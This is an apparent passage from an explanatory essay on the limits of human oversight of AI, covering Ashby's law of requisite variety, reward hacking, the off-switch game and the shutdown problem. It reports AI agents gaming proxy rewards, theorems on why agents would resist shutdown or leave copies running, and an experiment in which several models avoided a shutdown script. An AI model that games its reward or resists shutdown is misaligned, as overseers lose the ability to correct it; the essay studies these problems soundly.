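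Now replace the cleaner with a large AI system and its owner with a team of supervisors. To make things as easy as possible for them, assume that the system is honest, notices every problem and asks the team whenever it is unsure what they would want. As it takes on more work it may have more questions, and the team can answer only so many an hour. Four things might happen:

- The questions outrun the team, which loses control even though the system wants the team to keep it.
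- People find ways to think faster.
- The number of questions that matter stays level while the system grows.
- The team manages to convey everything the system needs to know about their wishes, and can then stop answering.

How long that last task would take depends on the length of the description, which nobody knows even roughly. A million bits might be enough if the system's concepts were close to human ones, and someone who could convey 10 bits a second would need about 28 hours to convey them. If an adequate description were as long as a detailed simulation of a brain, say 10¹⁵ bits, the same person would need about three million years.

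*The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in companies, is much more definite. It holds that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while human variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". Ten agents that each use one of ten tools have ten billion possible combinations, but measured in bits that is only 33, and an eleventh agent adds 3.3 more. The framework's inequality also covers only the behaviour that requires regulation, so if the payment tool is the only dangerous one, supervisors can treat every combination without a payment alike. The claim is also limited to unaided oversight, and the framework proposes aids, such as having each team supervise its own agents within limits set by the company.

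Another version of the argument uses chess. One AI plays White, and a human and a second AI share Black. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die. The partner makes all of Black's other moves and may use any piece. The die represents the difference in speed between people and machines. If the human tells the partner to win above all else, the partner may arrange Black's pieces so that a bad queen move can do little harm. The human keeps the same formal right to move but has less influence on the game. A queen on an open board can have up to 27 moves. With the option to pass, that gives the human at most 4.8 bits of choice after a six, or 0.8 bits per turn on average. If the partner leaves the queen only three moves, the average falls to 0.33 bits.

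The trouble comes partly from the instruction. People who play a game usually want to take part as well as win, and a partner that took this into account would leave the queen some room. The human also had more influence through the choice of instruction than through any queen move. Telling the partner to win, draw or lose takes only 1.58 bits, and it affects every move the partner makes.

### When the machine is the disturbance

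Ashby's law compares R's moves with D's, so it applies to human control only once someone decides who is R and who is D. One way to derive a limit on human control from the law is to treat people as R and machines as D. On this view, a growing number of advanced AI systems act in ways that disturb things people value, and people need a channel for corrections with enough capacity to undo the damage.

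This is a fair use of the law when the machine works for someone else. Forged invoices written by AI are a disturbance, in Ashby's sense, to the company accounts office that receives them. But the variety the law requires of the office depends on how many different responses it needs, not on how clever the forger is. If the office pays only invoices that match an order, one response deals with a million different forgeries. It would need more responses if forgers learned to create false orders as well.

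*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses variety to describe both sides of this balance. AI can increase the variety people can handle, as most technology has done, or the variety they have to handle. The paper's example of the second is questionable information arriving faster than existing institutions can check it.

The same machine can be a regulator for one person and a disturbance to another. A supermarket's pricing agent helps the supermarket hold its profits steady when costs change, but for customers the new prices are disturbances. The supermarket's manager does not need a response to each price change, though a customer may.

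### Naming the target

Ashby adds a principal to the game in the same chapter as the law. His first table has the rows b a c, a c b and c b a, and R can force any of the three letters. Now the principal names a letter before each round, and R plays as follows:

| Target | D picks row 1 | D picks row 2 | D picks row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | β | α | γ |
| b | α | γ | β |
| c | γ | β | α |

The principal gets the chosen letter every time without knowing which row D picked or which column R played. Naming one of three letters takes 1.58 bits. The principal could also ask for a sequence, such as a, b, a, c, c, a, and R would produce it whatever D did.

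If the table had a million rows, each containing an a, a b and a c, R would have to find the right column for any of a million disturbances, a variety of about 20 bits. The principal would still send only 1.58 bits. Similarly, a taxi passenger in a city with a million addresses gives the driver about 20 bits at the start of the journey and leaves the traffic to the driver. Knowing how to drive wouldn't help the passenger do this.

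In one of Ashby's exercises, a principal wants to determine the outcome at 20 bits a second. Disturbances arrive at 5 bits a second, but only 2 of those bits would affect the outcome if the regulator did nothing. The link from the principal to the regulator therefore needs a capacity of at least 20 bits a second, and the link from the disturbance to the regulator needs at least 2. If the disturbances that would affect the outcome grew a thousandfold, the second link would need much more capacity, but the principal's link could stay the same.

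A person therefore doesn't need to match a machine's variety to direct it. But the result depends on a perfect regulator that obeys, and on a target that means the same thing to the person and the machine. A passenger who asks for "the station" in a city with three stations may end up at the wrong one, however well the driver handles traffic.

The same reasoning applies to the supervisors who couldn't keep up with an AI system's questions. The number of questions depends on how unsure the system is about their wishes, not on how much work it does. A system that had learned how its supervisors weigh cost against delay could route a thousand vans without asking about any. But if new kinds of choices kept coming up, such as whether to close a depot in a poor district, the number of questions could still grow.

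### What the machine must learn about the goal

A limit remains on the principal's side. Ashby doesn't state it, but his entropy proof yields it with a change of letters. Put the person's goal, G, in place of the disturbance and the machine's choice, A, in place of the response. E is now the mismatch between what the person wanted and what the machine did. Ashby's condition on the columns becomes

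H(E|A) ≥ H(G|A)

This holds if, for any given choice by the machine, different goals lead to different mismatches. The rest of his proof carries over and gives

H(E) ≥ H(G) − I(G;A)

The uncertainty about the mismatch is at least the uncertainty about the goal, minus the information that the machine's choice carries about the goal.

Take the principal with 1,024 equally likely wishes for dinner. Number the dinners from 0 to 1,023, and let the mismatch be how many places the delivered dinner is past the one the principal wanted, with 0 following 1,023. Suppose the principal's message supplies 5 bits and the agent's memory of the household supplies another 2. With 7 bits, the agent can narrow 1,024 wishes to eight, and at least 3 bits of mismatch remain. The table assumes that the agent always narrows the wishes to a block of neighbouring numbers and then delivers one of them:

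| Bits known about the wish | Wishes still possible | Chance of the right dinner | Mismatch (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 12.5% | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

As with Ashby's law, low entropy doesn't guarantee success, and the number of bits doesn't measure how bad the mismatches are. If neighbouring dinners are similar, an agent with 7 bits does better to deliver a dinner from the middle of its eight candidates, which will be two places out on average, than one at the end, which will be 3.5 places out on average. The entropy is 3 bits in both cases.

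The bound also weakens if one dinner can satisfy several of the principal's wishes. Suppose the wishes fall into groups of eight, and any dinner in a group would satisfy all eight wishes equally well. Then the condition on mismatches fails, and the bound falls by 3 bits, as it does with buffering. An agent that knew only the group would have 7 bits and could still please the principal every time.

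I(G;A) includes all the machine's information about the goal, whatever the source. AI training text contains a great deal about what people like to eat, and an agent can also watch what a household throws away. This information reduces the uncertainty before the principal sends any message. If the household wants one of 32 favourites half the time, and one of the other 992 dinners the rest of the time, the entropy of its wishes is 8.5 bits instead of 10. These sources can mislead, because a record of purchases includes things people bought in a hurry and regretted.

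Goals that last take fewer bits per day to convey. If the principal's wish changed once a month instead of once a day, 10 bits a month would be enough, or about a third of a bit a day, however many decisions the agent made in between. But greater capability can add to H(G) by opening up choices that nobody had to consider before. Twenty new yes-or-no choices can add 20 bits if the principal cares about all of them and the answers are independent, but only 3 bits if the principal cares about three of them.

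*The Alignment Bottleneck* proves a closely related limit on how often a machine must be wrong. In the simplest case there are W equally likely goals, each with its own right action, and the machine receives at most C bits about the current goal. Then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ W

With 1,024 goals and 7 bits, the machine must be wrong at least 20% of the time. The agent in the table is wrong 87.5% of the time because its 7 bits always leave eight candidates. If it instead received all 10 bits on 70% of days and none on the others, it would still average 7 bits a day but would be wrong only about 30% of the time. The error rate therefore depends on how the principal distributes the bits as well as how many there are.

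More data doesn't remove this limit. Since the goals are equally likely, labels about earlier goals can't help with a new one. A second informative answer about the current goal would help, because it would increase C. But if people have only a vague idea of what they want, asking them again may produce the same vague answer. *The Alignment Bottleneck* also suggests that once feedback contains no more useful information, further training tends to fit quirks in the feedback, which would be consistent with reports that AI models flatter their users.

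A person can identify one wish out of 1,024 by answering ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, and one out of a million by answering twenty. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* estimates that people supply 1 to 2 bits each time they compare two answers from an AI model. It predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap in capacity, measured in bits, and only logarithmically with the accuracy required. If a machine could distinguish a million times as many cases as a person, the gap would be 20 bits, and the formula would require at least ten comparisons, plus more for accuracy. The actual number may be higher, because people rarely know in advance which comparisons would be most informative.

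### One man-power

The enemy in Ashby's exercise can vary its manoeuvres by ten million bits a day. The general receives only 576,000 bits of intelligence a day and can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders, so he cannot choose every response himself and has to delegate. Suppose he divides the front among 100 colonels, each of whom faces 100,000 bits a day. A colonel with two signallers would receive 115,200 bits a day and could dictate orders as fast as the general. The colonels would then have enough capacity, provided that no enemy move requires several of them to respond together. If the general gives each colonel one of 1,024 objectives every morning, he needs 10 bits per colonel, or 1,000 bits in all, which he can dictate in two minutes.

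Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more" as far as regulation was concerned. He left it to the future to test this statement, and thought its chief virtue was that it was exact and uncompromising.

Ashby's remark is about how many disturbances one person can deal with personally. It doesn't conflict with the next part of his chapter, where an obedient regulator gives its principal complete control. An order to invade a country takes very few bits, and a great many people then supply the variety needed to carry it out. Bits measure how precisely someone can specify an outcome, not how much harm or good it does. Officials may also tell a dictator only what he wants to hear, and colonels may have ambitions of their own, which are problems that a faster telephone line would not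 solve.

Ashby calculates how much selection a person can save by building a regulator instead of doing the work themselves. A water bath that needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between heating and cooling, needs 36,500 bits of selection in a year. If its owner can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat provides about 36 times as much in a year as the owner used to build it. Under the law, a person cannot magnify their own capacity directly, but can supplement it from other sources. Here, the other source is the water, because the thermostat gets information about the temperature from it rather than from the owner.

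The same method can work on a larger scale. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men must keep the temperature and humidity constant in 2,000 rooms. If each room needed as many corrections as the bath, each man would make 10,000 a day, or one every three seconds of an eight-hour shift. But the twenty might cope easily as mechanics maintaining 2,000 air-conditioners. A doctor who kept the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

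Ashby went further and asked whether people could use their present powers to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He raised this question in the last chapters of his book, which he called somewhat speculative, but he still saw his theory as a reason to build machines more capable than people. Some later writers have instead taken the theory as a reason to think that people could not direct such machines.

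Delegation can reduce the principal's own capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* discusses the payments company Klarna, which used AI assistants for two-thirds of its customer-service chats and reported better results. The paper suggests that Klarna may have lost some of its own ability to deal with customers as its workforce shrank. It also cites research in which people who regularly used language models did worse on neural, linguistic and behavioural measures. Similarly, a general whose colonels have run the war for years might find it hard to take over from one of them.

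### Agreeing on many objectives

Someone still has to set the targets, and usually several people have a say. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how long people and capable AI agents would take to agree. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. For each task, an objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages until, for every task, any two agents' estimates of the expected score differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

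*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives three lower bounds, each up to a constant factor, on the number of bits the agents must exchange. ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start, and D is the number of states in the smallest task.

| Method of reaching agreement | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Any method | M N² log(1/ε) |
| Any method that doesn't leave the agents' beliefs further apart than they began | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
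| Agents first construct shared starting beliefs, and each message shifts their beliefs only moderately | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The lower bound on the number of bits any method needs doubles when the number of tasks doubles, and quadruples when the number of agents doubles. Greater precision adds less, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the bound by only half. The bound holds even for agents that are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message correctly, so a cleverer machine could not avoid it.

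However, these are worst-case results. Nayebi proves the general bound by constructing objectives and beliefs for which each pair of agents has to exchange enough bits about each task. This shows that no method can get by with little communication in every case, but some cases may still require only a little. If a thousand objectives all followed from ten principles, the agents could discuss the ten principles instead.

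Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. The general bound supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For one person and one machine with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits if the constant is one, roughly the content of 3,300 characters of plain text. With a billion objectives it gives 27 billion bits, which a person conveying 10 bits a second would need about 84 years to communicate. Including more people also raises the bound steeply. If N were everyone on Earth, N² would be over 6 × 10¹⁹, which is a strong reason to use representatives.

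The third bound can be very large even for a single task. An environment with 30 on-off features has about a billion states, so if ν is 0.1, the Dν term is about 100 million. But this bound assumes that the agents reconcile their beliefs about the whole environment before they discuss the objective, which isn't always necessary. For example, a household and its shopping agent can agree on dinner without first agreeing on the probability of each possible state of the kitchen.

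Nayebi also proves that agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement, in a number of messages that grows in proportion to D. The guarantee is almost useless for agents with limited computing power. With two agents, one task and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's estimate of the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. That estimate is an upper limit for one method, and another might be much faster.

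Changing the method helps less with rare dangers. If two agents differ only about a hazard that occurs in one case in a million, and they learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random cases, they will need about a million draws to find the difference. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large environments. The proof shows that random sampling misses rare cases where such behaviour could occur, but it doesn't show that a machine will exploit them. Nayebi recommends searching deliberately for the most dangerous cases instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

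Nayebi also advises agreeing on a short list of values, delegating, or revealing objectives to the machine gradually. Nayebi has since proposed such a list for corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off.

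## What happens when the machine's goal leaves out part of what people want?

Ashby's theory starts from a goal someone has already chosen, so it can't show what happens when a machine works towards the wrong one. An errand agent could deliver exactly the dinner its instructions describe and still serve nuts to a guest who is allergic to them. More recent theorems address how much harm an incomplete goal can do, whether a machine could learn the full goal by watching people, and whether it would let people correct its goal later.

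### The attribute nobody mentioned

Suppose a household has £200 a week and cares about only two things, the quality of its dinners and the money it has left. It tells an agent to make the dinners as good as possible and gives it access to the bank account. If the agent spends q pounds on dinners, m = 200 − q pounds are left. Dinners improve with spending, but by less and less, so the household's satisfaction, in points, is

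U = 20√q + m

| Spent on dinners | Money left | Points from dinners | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | £175 | 100 | 275 |
| £100 | £100 | 200 | 300 |
| £200 | £0 | 283 | 283 |
| £400 | −£200 | 400 | 200 |
| £900 | −£700 | 600 | −100 |

The household starts by spending £25 on dinner. At first the agent helps by spending more, but beyond £100 the household would benefit more from saving each extra pound than from spending it on dinner. The dinners still get better, so the agent keeps spending until it can't borrow any more.

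Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a machine whose proxy goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. People always want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. They prove that, in a wide class of cases, if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

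This outcome isn't necessarily bad. With no overdraft, the household would end up with 283 points, more than it had at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to guarantee serious harm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough, and how far depends on the level of satisfaction people name. Any fixed proxy that leaves something out will then eventually push them below that level. If each pound spent on dinners were always worth 2 points, the first condition would fail, and the household would gain from every pound the agent borrowed.

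Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they add the four scores together. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and the service shifts resources to them evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four scores reach 5, which would make the proxy appear to work. The total then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

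The theorem assumes that the machine increases its proxy as far as possible, that nobody changes the proxy, and that the machine can always turn a loss in one attribute into a gain in another. In practice, attributes often support each other. Shops might refuse to serve an agent that had run up large debts, and then the dinners would get worse too. How much this protects the household depends on how soon the shops refuse.

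A proxy can also fail badly even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a small reward for a step toward the real goal. Suppose a designer gives an agent 100 points for serving dinner and, as encouragement, 1 point for each minute it holds the ingredients. If the agent can serve dinner only about once every 1,000 minutes, serving it earns about 0.1 points a minute on average. Holding the ingredients forever earns 1 point a minute, so an agent that maximises its average reward never cooks dinner.

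### Rewards that cannot be gamed

In a boat-racing game, one agent went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies are safe from this kind of reward hacking. Let J₁ be the expected reward of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) under the proxy, and J₂ its expected reward under the true standard. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

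J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy could improve the proxy score and make the true result worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
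| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The two safe proxies are safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, scores 0.5 on both the proxy that ignores the kitchen and the true standard. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on that proxy but 1 on the true standard. Switching from the second behavior to the first raises the proxy score and lowers the true score, so the proxy is hackable.

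Skalse and colleagues prove that if the machine can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each thing happens. If two rewards weigh cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen differently, some exchange of one for the other will raise one reward and lower the other reward. A policy can make that exchange by adjusting its probabilities. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum.

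But many hackable proxies are harmless. A proxy that valued the kitchen at 0.999 instead of 1 would be hackable. The proxy in the last row of the table is also hackable, but a robot with time for every room would get its best proxy score by cleaning the whole house, which is what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict because it also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true one, even when the agent is unlikely to reach it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

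They also prove that if the machine has only a finite list of policies, some of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This is a reason to restrict a machine to a short list of actions. But the proof starts from the true reward, so it doesn't help a designer who can't write that reward down.

Later work uses a looser standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under an existing policy, such as a company's current practice. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with its method isn't hackable in this sense. This guarantee is more useful than the strict definition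 allows, but it only ensures a result no worse than the existing policy, which may be poor.

### Learning goals from behaviour

If people can't write down everything they want, a machine might work it out by watching them. Suppose a man orders fish every Friday, although he could have steak. He may like fish and choose well, hate fish and always choose the worst option, or not care what he eats and order fish out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders.

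Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the machine can already predict everything the person will do. Asking the person doesn't settle it either, because someone who always acted against their own wishes might also misreport them.

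Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a couple of minus signs, so the explanation that a man hates fish and chooses badly is about as simple as the explanation that he likes fish and chooses well. Pure habit is close to the simplest explanation possible, because it adds almost nothing to the behaviour that every explanation has to account for. They also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than these, because human biases are complicated. The results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation was a single symbol.

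People nevertheless routinely infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. A designer can build in such assumptions, such as that people usually mean what they say. Training a language model on people's explanations of one another probably gives it many of these assumptions, but relying on this assumes that the explanations are mostly right. The earlier bound on information about a goal doesn't cover where these assumptions come from, though a machine needs them to interpret a message as evidence of what someone wants.

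### Correcting the goal along the way

The household could also check its bank balance after a week and change its instructions, just as the principal in Ashby's diagram can name a new target at any time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this possibility to their model and find that it doesn't help in the worst case. The machine could spend an enormous amount of money on a tiny improvement in the dinners before anyone reacted, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

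A better result follows from assuming that the machine is efficient, meaning it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to improve the proxy. People can then choose a proxy that helps for a while by listing the attributes that currently give them the most value for the resources used. When the household spends £25 on dinners, another pound is worth 2 points if spent on dinners and 1 point if left in the bank, so better dinners are a good goal. At £100, another pound is worth the same either way, and the household should stop the machine.

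The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the agent raises spending by £10 a week and the household checks every week, spending will stop at £105 and the household will end up less than a tenth of a point short of the best possible result. If the agent can raise spending from £25 to £900 between checks, the household falls from 275 points to −100 before it can respond. As with the data-rate theorem, the outcome depends on how much damage can build up between corrections.

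Another solution is to have the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The agent would then have to improve the dinners without spending more than £25, so any improvement would be a real gain. This is easy with two attributes, but an agent in the real world would have to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two approaches. At each step, the machine trades only between the attributes that currently matter most and least, and keeps the rest fixed. In their model, under some further mathematical conditions, the machine eventually reaches the best possible state.

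All of this depends on the machine accepting its new instructions, an assumption built into Ashby's diagram. An agent whose only goal is to make dinners as good as possible has a reason to reject a spending limit, because the limit would make the dinners worse.

### The off-switch game

A machine might accept correction if it treated its goal as possibly wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

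*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

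Asking helps because it avoids the bookings Alice would dislike. There is a 40% chance of such a booking, with an average loss of 20, so asking adds 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the assistant instead believes the value lies between −10 and 90, asking adds only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

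The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If the assistant were certain that the hotel was worth 40 to Alice, asking could only do harm, because she might refuse by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, since its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the advantage of asking is

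Δ = σ²s − |μ|c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow the real value. If the answers were random, s would be zero and asking would never help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

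Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. They assume that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

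### When the machine ignores the answer

Neth shows how little error it takes to change the assistant's decision. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with some small probability, perhaps because of a bad line or because she is deceiving herself. Asking then has these values:

| Assistant's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, with no errors | Ask, with 5% errors | Error rate above which it books without asking |
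|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 | 1.2% |

The confident assistant stops asking Alice once more than about one answer in 80 is misleading. It may also book the hotel even if she says no. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading. If Alice says no, there is an 84% chance that she really dislikes the hotel. But the average loss if she dislikes it is only 5 points, while the average gain if she likes it is 45, so the assistant books it and gains about 3 points on average. Neth concludes that wanting to learn a person's wishes is different from deferring to them.

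This may be reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs are accurate. But the off-switch game was supposed to make a machine safe even when its designers couldn't specify the right goal. If the machine defers only when it has suitable beliefs about human preferences, the designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be as hard as specifying the goal. The consequences could also be much worse than an unwanted hotel room. In another of Russell's examples, a machine's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

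Neth also objects that some machines may not choose to learn at all. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation in general, so an agent that understood its own limits would not be certain of updating correctly. These points remove the guarantee, although a machine might still defer in nearly every case. Neth doubts that anyone has good grounds for assuming it would.

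### Agents that prefer to keep running

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks when an agent would interfere with its own shutdown button. Suppose a research agent expects to discover five facts if it keeps running and two if someone shuts it down. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent expects 3.5 facts. If it can reduce that chance to 10%, it expects 4.7. An agent that wants as many facts as possible will therefore try to prevent the shutdown. An agent that expected to do better by shutting down would try to get someone to press the button.

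Thornley proves this without assuming that the agent maximises an average. The proof requires an agent that thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of what it likes, and doesn't mind interfering with the button. Designers could try to train the agent to be averse to interfering, but Thornley argues that they couldn't be confident that the aversion was strong and general enough.

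An agent that didn't care whether anyone pressed the button would have no reason to interfere with it. Thornley's next theorem shows that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Suppose the research agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer five in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. If runs of either length can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long run. The agent can be indifferent about at most six of these pairs, so it will care which run it gets in at least 30.

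A patient agent will also make sacrifices to control the shutdown button. Suppose it would rather discover five facts today and eight tomorrow than six on each day, and would rather discover six on each day than six today and then shut down. It must then prefer five today and eight tomorrow to six today and a shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid being shut down tomorrow. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and most useful work requires some patience.

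Shutting down may also involve more than obeying a request to stop. *Human Control* (2023) separates an agent's decision to obey from whether the whole system, including any subagents, stops. For example, an errand agent might obey at once but leave a copy running on another computer. The paper's definition also includes the agent's earlier decisions, which could influence whether the person ever asks it to stop.

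Thornley's theorems about indifference and patience assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley suggests dropping this assumption. An agent with incomplete preferences could have no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, and still have none if the long run had five. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this research to the off-switch game by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person.

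Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They trained agents to choose at random among the possible game lengths and to collect as many coins as they could in the time they had. The agents did both almost perfectly. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this sacrifices too much performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long game ten, an agent that extends the game half the time averages 5.5 coins instead of ten. But if the extension delays a shutdown that people want, the training is meant to make the agent give up those coins. The objection is stronger when the extra time is harmless, as when a robot recharges its battery.

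### What a request to stop tells the machine

Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that a request to shut down gives the agent new information. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10, shutting down at zero and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks continuing has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, continuing is worth about 9, so it prefers to keep running. An urgent request to stop might raise that estimate to 5%, which would make continuing worth about −40, and the agent would then prefer to shut down. An agent that cared about respecting people's wishes would have a further reason to comply.

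This reply works only if the agent's goal includes what the catastrophe would destroy. The agent that cares only about dinners could learn from an urgent request that the household was nearly bankrupt and still have no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that agents with little concern for human preferences might resist, but argues that Thornley's theorems don't show that future agents will be like this. The theorems show which assumptions lead an agent to interfere with the button, and experiments are needed to tell whether a real machine fits those assumptions.

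Thorstad reviews one such experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the strongest models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

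The experiment used a single task in which resisting shutdown did no harm, so Thorstad considers it weak evidence about catastrophes. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested. The original instructions covered solving problems but left out accepting a shutdown, so the resistance may partly reflect an incomplete goal rather than a fixed tendency to keep running. For most of the models that resisted, adding the missing instruction nearly eliminated the resistance. Grok 4 still resisted about one time in 50 under the strongest wording, a rate that would matter much more for an agent that could do serious damage in a single run.

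## Can it be proved in advance that a machine will stay aligned?

Experiments like the shutdown test can find failures, but a pass doesn't show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result may also no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

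A proof could cover cases that nobody has tested. But some writers argue that two theorems about computer programs, one by Alan Turing and one by H. G. Rice, make it impossible to prove an advanced AI system safe.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and running a program doesn't always show which kind it is. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a machine with only five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Someone who gave up after 47 million steps might have concluded that it would run forever.

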